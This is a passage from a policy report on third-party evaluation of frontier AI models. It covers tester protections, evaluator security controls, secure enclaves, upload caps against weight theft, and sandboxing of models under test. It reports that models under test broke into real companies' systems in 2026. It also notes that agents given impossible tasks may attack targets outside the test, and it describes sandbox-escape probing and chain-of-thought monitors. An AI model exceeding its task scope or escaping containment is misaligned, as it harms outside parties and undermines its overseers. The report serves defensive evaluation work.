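California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general or federal authorities. It covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Outside red-teamers on contract are not employees, so the law doesn't protect most of the people in this section. SB 1047, the predecessor bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors and even unpaid advisers, a description that fits Labenz fairly well.

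The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, covered independent contractors as well as employees. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives any individual immunity under trade secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. But releasing a badly controlled model may not break any law, so this immunity may not protect a tester who reports it.

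A simpler solution would be to add a one-sentence exception to the agreement, permitting confidential reports to the board and to named public authorities. This would protect contractors and volunteers without waiting for legislation. Testers could also ask for a date after which they may speak about a released product. At least one GPT-4 red-teamer spoke after the launch. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety expert, warned in the Financial Times (2023) that plug-ins, which connected ChatGPT to other services, could leave humans "out of the loop".

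### Developers as gatekeepers

In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a Mozilla Foundation-supported report, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) argue that choosing their own testers lets developers favour research that matches their priorities or threatens them less commercially. OpenAI acknowledged that its GPT-4 red team leaned towards English-speaking academics from the US, Canada and Britain. Harrington and Vermeulen also cite *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), in which Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped applicants get access.

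None of this proves that a developer rejected anyone for being too critical. Companies rarely publish their reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether a company rejected someone for security or for convenience. That is why the reasons should be recorded, even if most of the decisions are fair.

The security case for selection is strongest for helpful-only models and other versions that the public will never get. Selection also helps researchers, because a developer that sees only prompts can't tell a safety researcher from an attacker. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts doing research in the public interest. Midjourney closed several paid accounts without a refund while researchers were testing whether its image generator copied protected work. A developer that knows who its testers are can exempt them from such bans.

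Uninvited researchers need a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and within set rules. In the US they may worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that people who are entitled to use a system don't violate the act merely by using it for an improper purpose. Harrington and Vermeulen think jailbreaking a model through one's own account is therefore arguably just a breach of the terms of service, but that the uncertainty still discourages research. The Justice Department has said it won't prosecute good-faith security research, but its policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account.

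Of the six developers in the Mozilla report, only OpenAI and Anthropic had an explicit safe harbour for security research in 2024, and it was unclear whether any of the six protected research on a model's behaviour. On its bounty page on the platform Bugcrowd, OpenAI does offer "Safe Harbor protection" for research on model issues that follows its policy. Anthropic's former disclosure programme had HackerOne's standard safe harbour, but the separate field for an AI safe harbour was blank. A safe harbour protects the act of testing but doesn't release testers from an NDA, which governs what they may say afterwards.

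Developers can sometimes control the test setting instead of vetting each tester. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI let a large crowd attack their models. The organisers provided secure laptops and a process for reporting flaws, and testers could enter forbidden prompts without being banned. This worked for models with ordinary safeguards, but it would be reckless with a helpful-only model that can assist with a weapon.

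For the more dangerous versions, Harrington and Vermeulen's proposal to have an independent body manage researchers' access is more promising. That body could judge the research plans, and the developer could keep the right to reject a person on stated security grounds. The National AI Research Resource pilot, an American public programme that distributes computing power and model access donated by companies, is a partial precedent. OpenAI gave it $1.25 million in credits for work that included safety research. Anthropic also gave credits, but not for research on model safety.

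Since the criticism of 2024, developers have opened up more to people who attack their safeguards than to people with their own research questions. In 2024, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told Axios that many earlier bounties had specifically excluded jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI now pay for jailbreaks all year, but they set the questions, choose the participants and control what the participants publish. Researchers they turn down can still test the public versions, but they risk losing their accounts.

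## Information security requirements for evaluation organisations

An organisation can protect a model better than a lone tester can, because it can employ security staff, issue its own laptops and keep its records in one place. However, it also holds more data that could be stolen. For example, an evaluator that has tested five models from two developers may hold transcripts from all five, including working attacks. Developers therefore need to know how an organisation handles data as well as whom it employs.

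### From the first security check to the last deletion

Hurel and colleagues rated the risks of each kind of access and tabulated controls against them. They sort the controls into technical ones (built into software or hardware), procedural ones (things people do) and contractual ones (promises the parties sign), and mark each group as the developer's responsibility or a joint one. The table below lists the main controls in the order an evaluator would meet them.

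| Stage | Control | Kind | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | Assessment of the evaluator's security | Contractual | Joint |
| Before access | Security screening of staff | Procedural | Joint |
| Opening accounts | Approval of access on a need-to-know basis | Procedural | Developer |
| Opening accounts | Multifactor sign-in, hardware keys, least privilege | Technical | Developer |
| During tests | Session logging and review | Procedural | Joint |
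| During tests | Review of query patterns | Procedural | Developer |
| Storage | Policies for storing, sending and keeping transcripts | Procedural | Joint |
| Notice | Report of a breach or other incident | Contractual | Joint |
| Notice | Report of a dual-use capability within a set number of hours | Contractual | Joint |
| Closing | Automatic expiry of credentials | Technical | Developer |
| Closing | Termination checklist | Procedural | Joint |
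| Closing | Destruction of data | Contractual | Joint |

The process starts with an assessment of the evaluator's "security posture", its general state of protection. A developer might ask who can open the evaluator's files, whether its laptops are encrypted, and how soon a departing employee loses access. Hurel and colleagues would make this assessment mandatory, but they don't say what an evaluator must show to pass, so each developer can set its own standard.

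Under the principle of least privilege, each person gets only the access their task requires. If eight people work on a biology test and only two of them run prompts on the version without guardrails, the other six shouldn't have access to it. AISI's named list for each group of staff serves the same purpose.

Hardware keys protect people when they sign in. Most evaluations, however, run as programs that send thousands of queries overnight, and a program can't touch a hardware key. It uses an API key instead, which is a string of characters that anyone can copy. A hardware key can protect the account that issues API keys, but the evaluator still has to keep the API keys out of shared documents and test code.

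Session logs show who used the model and when, which helps both parties notice a stolen key or an employee who goes beyond the agreed tests. Logging conflicts with AISI's wish to keep its questions from developers. As a compromise, the developer could log the account, the time and the number of queries, while the evaluator keeps the text. The developer would then notice a jump from 2,000 queries a day to 200,000, but would miss a handful of requests outside the agreement.

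The evaluator also has to store the model's answers to back up its findings, but a rival could train a model on thousands of saved answers. Hurel and colleagues recommend a strict contractual ban on "distillation-style" data logging, a term they don't define. A contract that limits what the evaluator may do with saved answers would make more sense than one that forbids saving them.

An evaluator has to report security breaches and any dual-use capability it discovers, meaning an ability with both legitimate and harmful uses. The parties agree in advance on a reporting deadline, set in hours. A short deadline gives the developer time to add a safeguard before the discovery spreads.

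Credentials should expire automatically when the work ends, so that access stops even if everyone forgets about the account. Deleting data is harder to arrange, because evaluators may still need it and nobody can prove that no copy survives. SecureBio, for example, publishes corrections when it finds errors in its reports, which it could hardly do after destroying the transcripts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists escrow among the options for evaluators' notes, where a third party would hold the notes and release them only under agreed conditions.

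Hurel and colleagues assign eight of their 21 groups of controls to the developer alone and the other 13 to the developer and evaluator jointly. They assign none to the evaluator alone, although only the evaluator can encrypt or delete the transcripts on its own server. Each party may assume that the other is handling a shared task, so a contract should name one of them as responsible for each task.

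Their table also has no row for model manipulation, even though they consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. The closest control is sandboxed fine-tuning, which they list under jailbreaks. In two rows, one of the controls they recommend is developing a security standard for third-party access, but a plan to write requirements doesn't yet provide any protection.

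### What the published standards ask for

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report addresses security most directly. Under the heading "security readiness", it asks for "strict data handling protocols", confidentiality agreements and "robust access controls". It says assessors must "demonstrate their capacity to responsibly handle privileged access before receiving it". It also calls for "sufficient security guarantees", particularly when the developer provides a model with fewer safeguards than the release version.

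An evaluator could not determine from these words whether it may keep transcripts on an employee's laptop. The Forum presents them as practices its member companies use or have considered, and says accreditation standards for assessors are at an early stage.

Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, through a membership body called the AI Evaluator Forum. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as a standard on the "independence, access, and transparency" of third-party evaluations, so its main purpose is to protect evaluations from the developer's influence. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, says publicly that it complies by asking for model versions without safety filters, disclosing its funding, never accepting payment that depends on the results, and keeping control of its analysis.

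Under AEF-1's heading on protecting sensitive information, SecureBio promises to "redact, anonymize, restrict, or otherwise withhold" material that is hazardous or protected intellectual property. This promise covers what SecureBio puts in a report. SecureBio's statement doesn't describe how it stores transcripts, who can open them or when it deletes them.

An evaluator has to keep parts of its tests secret from developers, as well as protecting developers' secrets. SecureBio says it keeps some test questions entirely private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on questions it has shared. A much higher score on the shared questions would suggest that a model had seen them in training. SecureBio also withholds the answers to its private tests and reports only summary scores, so that a developer can't train a model to pass particular questions.

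The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators, in July 2026. Government institutes in ten jurisdictions, including Britain, the US, the EU and Kenya, belong to the network. The guide covers how to choose a test, get a model's best performance, write the code and find errors. UK AISI expects such guidance to make evaluations easier to compare.

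The guidance has no section on information security. It advises keeping benchmark questions or answers private, but only to keep scores accurate. It also covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities, and leaves out attacks on safeguards and tests of AI agents. Evaluators who do those excluded kinds of testing are more likely to hold a working jailbreak or run a model that can hack.

Appendix 3.5 of the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct ...", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. This carries more weight than the Frontier Model Forum's wording because a company that signs the code makes a commitment to a regulator. But developers could disagree about which evaluators are "adequately qualified". One could consider an evaluator unqualified because its staff use their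 own laptops, while another accepts the same evaluator.

Charnock and colleagues suggest more concrete measures for embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. The measures, which draw partly on guides from NIST, the US standards agency, are laptops managed by the developer, session limits, two-factor authentication, escorted access, activity logs, limits on taking copies offsite, and terms for revoking access.

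They also describe how measures that protect the model well can undermine the evaluation. Vetting and escorts slow the work down, and tight limits can stop evaluators from following up an unexpected finding. If the developer controls the evaluators' notes, outsiders may doubt that the findings are independent.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 attest

An evaluator can also offer security evidence that isn't specific to AI, such as the SOC 2 report that software companies routinely ask their suppliers for. In this report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on an organisation's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The security criteria always apply, but others, including those for confidentiality and privacy, are optional. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked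 over a period, usually several months.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It requires an organisation to identify its risks, choose controls and keep reviewing them, and a certification body checks that the organisation does so. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

Either document is good evidence that an organisation reliably does routine security work, such as closing the accounts of people who leave and practising its response to a breach. This covers a good part of the table above, which includes routine problems such as stolen passwords and forgotten accounts.

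But the organisation decides which of its systems the audit will cover. An evaluator's certificate might apply to its office network and exclude the cloud servers on which it tests models, so a developer has to check the scope. By default, neither document shows whether a sandbox can contain a model with hacking skills, whether the evaluator can recognise a biology transcript that is too dangerous to keep, or whether the organisation could keep out a foreign intelligence service. A certified company can also still have an over-enthusiastic employee who leaks a model, as happened at Mistral's customer.

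### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published rules for testers after its models had reached real systems during external tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company has asked every organisation that tests pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the rules. Anthropic had paused external cyber evaluations of such models, and resumed them with the rules in place. It says it follows the same rules.

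By default, an evaluator must run cyber tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the model's API, and the evaluator must keep the API keys outside it. The evaluator checks this set-up before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

Before a run, the evaluator asks the model under test to look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the trial, which takes place offline and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic wants evaluators to test extensively for escapes before an evaluation because it may involve thousands of runs.

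The evaluator also confirms that each challenge can be solved. An agent given an impossible task, such as breaking into a server that is switched off, often looks for another way to finish and may attack something outside the test.

Every prompt has to state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a claim is false, the model may conclude that the real systems it can see are part of the simulation. An instruction still applies if the evaluator has made a mistake in the set-up.

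During the run, an automated monitor checks the model's thinking, actions and network traffic against the scope of the exercise. If the model goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

The last rule depends on how much the evaluator can see. A monitor can follow the model's reasoning only if the developer provides the chain of thought, so the evaluator needs this deeper access to keep the test secure as well as to interpret the results.

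These rules are much more specific than the Frontier Model Forum's, but they are meant to contain the model and, apart from the rule on API keys, don't protect Anthropic's secrets. They don't cover screening staff, storing transcripts or deleting data, though Anthropic's private contracts may. They apply in full when partners run cyber evaluations with their own sandboxes or agents, so a group that tests only biology with reduced biology safeguards appears to fall outside them. Anthropic doesn't say how it checks that partners comply, or what happens if they don't. It plans to refine the rules with its partners and to write companion rules for organisations that use Mythos 5.

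### One standard for every evaluator?

Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to the most advanced models. Developers decide case by case, and their expectations differ. If ten evaluators each want to work with five developers, they may have to negotiate 50 sets of security terms. With a common standard, each evaluator could go through one assessment and show the result to all five. The parties would still have to agree on the details of each test, but Charnock and colleagues think contract templates could save them from drafting every agreement from scratch.

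A common standard would also make refusals easier to judge. A developer can currently turn an evaluator away on security grounds without saying what was wrong. If the evaluator had already met a published standard, the developer would have to name a specific weakness or admit that it had another reason.

The main objection is cost. Published figures for what compliance costs a small non-profit are hard to find, but much of the cost doesn't depend on the evaluator's size. In a hypothetical case where a security officer, an outside audit and the necessary software cost $250,000 a year, they would take up 2.5% of a $10 million budget but half of a $500,000 one. A university team that tests one model a year also can't spread the cost over many engagements.

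Evaluators also have trouble raising money. The international network's guidance describes them as often "resource constrained", and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. The plan proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members and providing the first money. The fund could reasonably pay for evaluators' security too, since that would protect the developers' own models.

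A single standard also may not fit every evaluation project. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used AEF-1, a standard that evaluators designed for third-party tests of developers' systems, to study publicly documented evaluation projects, including several in Africa. It found that AEF-1 fitted some of the projects imperfectly. AEF-1 covers independence and access, but a security standard could have the same problem. A team that tests a released model in Swahili shouldn't need the same defences as a team that holds a model without safeguards.

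A fixed standard may also go out of date. The controls that Hurel and colleagues published in May 2026 included nothing on checking that a sandbox is sealed, which was Anthropic's first rule three months later.

The stronger case is for common requirements that become stricter as evaluators get more access to the model. An evaluator that queries a version intended for release, with its safeguards on, might need only secure sign-in, keys that expire and a confidentiality agreement. One that receives a version without safeguards should also screen its staff, encrypt its transcripts and report breaches within hours. If the test involves the model's internals, the evaluator could work on the developer's machines, which would let a small group do sensitive work without building its own secure systems. The developer might be able to see the group's notes, however, so the contract would have to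 keep them private.

### Accreditation and licences

Under an accreditation scheme, an outside body checks evaluators and vouches for those that pass. A licensing scheme also makes it unlawful for an evaluator to do the work without a licence.

Proposals for accreditation are older than most of the standards above. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed an EU taskforce to vet, approve and periodically review third-party evaluators. The European think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to run an accreditation scheme covering competence, independence and integrity. It expects developers to share more information with accredited evaluators.

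The same think tank wanted the EU code to require outside assessments by default, with an exemption for a developer that can't find a qualified assessor within four weeks. If security requirements were so strict that only three organisations qualified, and all three were busy, the developer could release its model with no outside assessment. This is a reason not to let developers set the requirements, because the requirements affect how often developers can avoid assessment.

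In the US, the debate is over whether evaluators should need a licence. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates said the bill as a whole was weaker than the main one already before Congress.

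The security argument for licensing is that a government, unlike a developer, can search intelligence records for an applicant's links to a foreign state and bar a careless evaluator from working for any developer. Without licensing, an evaluator that loses one developer's trust can move to another, which may never learn why. Licensing would also make it harder for a developer to hire a lenient or careless evaluator to save money. This matters more as the law requires more outside review. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

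However, few organisations can do this work, and a slow licensing office could leave a developer without an evaluator in the weeks before a release. Officials could also refuse a licence to an evaluator whose findings embarrassed them or a favoured company. The office would need its own technical staff, and CAISI, the obvious American candidate, is very small.

A licence also needs a standard for officials to apply. If Congress required one now, officials would have to turn words like "robust" and "adequately qualified" into legal tests before evaluators and developers had agreed on what they mean. Voluntary accreditation is a better first step, starting with organisations that receive access to a model's internals or to a version without guardrails. The accrediting body could revise its requirements after each incident and tell evaluators exactly what to fix if they fail.

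## Ways to allow deep testing without handing over the model

A developer takes less risk if the evaluator never holds a copy of the model, however good the evaluator's security is. Four arrangements allow deep testing without handing over a copy, and they differ in where the weights are, how freely the evaluator can work, and whether the developer can watch.

| Arrangement | Where the weights are | What the tester can do | Can the developer see the test? |
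|---|---|---|---|
| Research API | Developer's servers | Use the operations the interface offers | Yes, though it may promise not to log |
| Secure enclave | Encrypted memory that neither side can read | Run code that both sides have approved | No, if the hardware works |
| Supervised work on the premises | Developer's servers | Whatever the developer's staff permit | Yes |
| Isolated facility | Machines of a government or neutral host | Whatever the host permits | Only what the host passes on |

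### Research APIs

An ordinary API takes a prompt and returns text. A research API also accepts requests such as "return the activations at layer 40" or "run this prompt again with that pattern suppressed". The developer's servers do the computation and send back only the result. This is called structured access. Bucknall and Trager wanted research APIs to include model families, sets of related models that differ in size or training. A tester could then compare a model with and without safety training to see what changed.

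A careless or dishonest tester can't leak the weights through a research API, because the tester never receives the file. The API doesn't protect the tester's questions, which arrive on the developer's servers as readable text. Some developers offer to keep no data, but *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators can't check whether they keep this promise. For this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

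### On-site work and neutral hosts

Supervised on-site testing, like the embedded assessments described earlier, takes place on the developer's machines. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries already use, such as document review rooms and a ban on wireless connections from visitors' devices. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that only some of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI model could summarise material too sensitive to share at all. The auditors would then need some assurance that the developer hadn't influenced the summary.

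On-site work suits open-ended investigation, because a tester who notices something odd can ask an engineer about it and try a new experiment an hour later. But the developer can see the whole test, and it has to find staff to supervise visitors in the busy weeks before a release.

An isolated facility keeps the test hidden from the developer. A government or neutral host receives the weights and runs them on machines with no outside connection, and the evaluator supplies the questions. Bucknall and colleagues propose an intermediary who can see the entire evaluation and tells each side what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control and both sides would have to trust the host. A government facility could also run tests that depend on classified information.

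In this arrangement, the developer still hands over the model, but to the host instead of the tester. A facility with models from five developers would be a very attractive target, and no developer could disable a stolen copy. AISI has joined Britain's science ministry and its National Cyber Security Centre in a research programme on infrastructure that can resist threats such as weight theft, according to the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*.

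### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. A developer and an evaluator can use one to combine their secrets on a single machine without either seeing the other's.

When a company such as Intel or AMD makes a processor, it burns in secret numbers that the processor uses to sign messages. The company publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine processor. Each time an enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops.

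*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a test on this foundation. Suppose an evaluator has 500 secret biology questions. The evaluator prepares the questions and the scoring code, while the developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. One of them rents a machine and starts the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.

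Both parties then use attestation to check what software the enclave is running. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before launching it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if even one character of the file changes. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and a random number that the checking party has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

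Each party compares the hashes with the ones it expects. If the software's source code is public and always builds into an identical file, anyone can build it and compute the correct hash. If the developer added a line that copied the questions to its own servers, the hashes wouldn't match, and the evaluator would refuse to upload anything.

The parties can exchange dummy versions of the model and the questions while they write their code. Each then uploads its code and its real files over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The enclave runs nothing until both have reviewed and approved the code. If some of the code is a trade secret, its owner can black out those lines, provided the software confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, such as matrix addition, which can't send data anywhere.

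Finally, the enclave runs the test, sends the output to the agreed recipients, and shuts down. This process keeps the weights hidden from the evaluator and the questions hidden from the developer.

Outputting a single score reveals little about the model, but a file with all 500 answers gives the evaluator the same transcripts it would have got through an API. The developer also has to check that the evaluator's code can't write pieces of the weights into the results.

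### From GPT-2 to Gemini

Staff from AISI and Anthropic tried this in 2024 with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial put no real secrets at risk. GPT-2, an openly available model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.

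The test worked, but it was slow for its size, taking 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing and approving the computation. The enclave hardware slows a computation by less than 5%. The pilot also left the model's architecture fully visible to the outside researcher, which a developer with a secret design wouldn't accept. Participants found that the process exposed them to a lot of technical detail and asked for something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser.

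The following year, a Cambridge team built a different prototype, described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). The team ran a compressed version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in Amazon enclaves without graphics chips. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. The team expects enclaves with graphics chips to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold.

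Their design would also let outsiders confirm that the released model is the checkpoint the evaluator tested. The enclave publishes the result along with a hash of the model, and users can later check that the service they are using runs a model with that hash.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such tests in which both sides had real secrets to protect. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. The prompts came from a reserve set held by MLCommons, a consortium that makes benchmarks, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own prompts on harmful content in the local context. Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI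 model*. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations.

Going from GPT-2 to a commercial model was a big advance, but Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. Rebuilding Gemini entirely from open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so the enclave ran some Google code that AVERI couldn't inspect. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the individual builds of the operating system. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

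Google's role in the attestation is the most serious of these gaps. The security of an enclave depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding against the user. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the developer that wasn't supposed to see the questions. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, and there is no sign that Google abused it. But an evaluator that distrusted Google would want the enclave in another company's cloud, and Google would then have to send its weights there.

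The model was also small enough to fit on one H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips. The team's next goal is enclaves that span many machines. Participants in the 2024 pilot had already warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model.

### Limiting how much data can leave

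Weights are unusually large for a secret. The trillion-parameter model above is about a terabyte. If the developer lets only one gigabyte a day leave the server, a thief who has broken in needs about 1,000 days to copy the model. Test results are much smaller. Pass-or-fail marks for 30,000 queries fit into about 4 kilobytes, and 30,000 full answers of 4 kilobytes each come to 120 megabytes.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes limiting how much data can leave the servers, which might work even if an attacker had completely taken them over. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025. A test server should be easier to limit than a commercial one, which has to send answers to millions of customers.

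A thief can shorten the 1,000 days by compressing the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could shrink a model by a factor of 16 to 100 if they repaired the copy afterwards with extra training. These ratios assume a model that starts at two bytes per parameter, so the one-byte model in this example would shrink by a factor of 8 to 50, and copying it would take 20 to 125 days.

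Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has a fixed chance of noticing the theft each day. If that chance is 1%, a theft that takes 1,000 days has about a 1-in-23,000 chance of going unnoticed (0.99^1,000), compared with 28% for one that takes 125 days and 82% for one that takes 20. The developer should therefore base the cap on the compressed size. If a test needs to send out only 10 megabytes a day, a cap of 20 megabytes would make the fastest theft take 1,000 days again.

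A one-gigabyte daily cap doesn't prevent distillation, because a distiller wants the model's answers, not its weights. At 4 kilobytes per answer, the roughly 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek come to 600 megabytes, less than one day's allowance. All 16 million exchanges in the three Chinese campaigns would come to 64 gigabytes, which would take about two months to send. An intruder on the server could send them much faster by shrinking them first. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, reduced answers to about 3% of their size by having a model rewrite them more concisely and then compressing the result. At that rate, the 64 gigabytes would take about two days.

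Their title suggests an even more efficient leak, but in this case ten bits from a stronger model helped only a little. A small model, Claude Haiku, revised its answers after asking a stronger one, Claude Opus, ten yes-or-no questions about each problem. Haiku then solved 23.3% of the school mathematics problems that it had got wrong and Opus had got right. It solved 19.1% when it answered its own ten questions instead, so most of the improvement came from thinking for longer. Developers have more reason to worry about ordinary distillation.

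Small secrets also fit under any practical cap. A model's hidden dimension is a single number, a jailbreak may be a paragraph, and an outline of a training method might take five pages. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining caps with identity checks and fast revocation of access, which are more effective than caps against the theft of small secrets.

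A cap can hinder honest testers too. Suppose a model has 100 layers with 10,000 values each, at two bytes per value. Its activations take up 2 megabytes per token, so a single 1,000-token prompt produces 2 gigabytes, twice the daily allowance. Testers would have to analyse the activations on the server and take away only their findings.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could publish a hash of its weights, run a test, and prove that the model with that hash answered 62 of 100 questions correctly. Later it could prove that the same model had written a particular reply to a customer. Outsiders could check both proofs without seeing the weights or having to trust a chip manufacturer.

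The main obstacle is the time needed to produce the proof. A large model performs many billions of multiplications for every token, and the proof has to cover all of them. Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower than their own. If proving a computation took 1,000 times as long as running it, a two-day test would take more than five years.

Zero-knowledge proofs also leave part of the privacy problem unsolved. The two auditing schemes that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed assume that the developer can see the whole audit, including the questions. A proof can show that the calculation was done correctly, but not that the questions were good or that the model hadn't seen them in training.

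### Do these tools remove the conflict?

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that, previously, either evaluators handed over their prompts or developers handed over their weights, and that double-blind evaluations "eliminate this compromise". That claim is nearly right for a fixed list of questions, provided the hardware is sound and someone other than the developer runs the machine. It is much less convincing for deep testing, because the OpenMined pilots sent prompts to a model and collected its answers, which is black-box access with better privacy.

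An enclave could in principle run code that reads activations or trains the model further. But interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally, rarely know in advance what code they need. They look at some activations, form a guess, change the code and look again. If a researcher revised the code 20 times in a day and each revision took 28 minutes to approve, the approvals would take more than nine hours. The developer could approve a class of operations beforehand, but the more it allows, the more ways a dishonest tester has to extract secrets. Supervised access on the developer's premises is probably better for this kind of work, even though the developer can see what the researcher does.

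Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all the parties to be online at the same time. This makes scheduling difficult when a tester has only a few days with the model, because office hours in London and California barely overlap. A developer that starts setting up an enclave in the week before a release will run out of time, so it is better to set one up before the model is ready, using a dummy version.

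The hardware also has flaws. In 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack on enclaves that use Intel, AMD and Nvidia chips. The attacker has to compromise the operating system and spend about three minutes placing a small device between a memory chip and the motherboard, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The attacker can then extract the keys that sign attestations and run AI software unprotected while the machine still appears secure, SecurityWeek reported.

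The attack requires physical access, so the data centre's operator can carry it out but a remote tester can't. The evaluator's questions are therefore at risk if the developer hosts the enclave, and the weights are at risk if the evaluator hosts it. A neutral host is safer for both parties, but they then have to trust the host, and the enclave was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

Hiding a test from the developer can also make misuse easier. An enclave that hides 500 biology questions would also hide a tester's request for a helpful-only model to help with an attack. The developer would see only approved code and an encrypted file. It could limit the number of questions or have the enclave return only scores, but it couldn't notice a suspicious request. For helpful-only models, the developer should therefore still vet the people who write the questions.

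Secrecy about an evaluator's methods can also make a test worse. After METR audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic realised from the final report that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. An evaluator could keep its questions secret but still discuss its general approach with the developer.

With a research API, the developer decides which operations to offer, and the tester can't easily confirm that the activations it receives are complete or come from the right model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this risk to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected an emissions test and changed their behaviour. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, because it normally knows when one is taking place and runs the system itself.

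Attestation can prove which model ran, but this helps only if the developer also attests the version it sells. Otherwise the developer could load a well-behaved model into the enclave and release a different one. Brundage and colleagues describe a level of auditing rigorous enough to rule out serious deception by the company, which they consider not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

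## Containment of models under test, and its failures in 2026

Enclaves, upload caps and research APIs protect a model from outsiders. Testers also have to keep the model from harming outsiders, and success at one doesn't help with the other. In 2026, models under test broke into real companies' systems even though, as far as anyone has reported, the model weights stayed on the developers' servers and no unauthorised person used the models.

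A model can do this because an AI agent has two parts. The model runs on the developer's servers and writes commands as text. A program on the evaluator's machine runs the commands and sends back the results. If that machine can reach the internet, so can the agent, however well the developer guards the weights.

In spring 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights, and blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. It later acknowledged that this work had not covered evaluations, especially those in third parties' environments.

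### What a sandbox for hacking tests contains

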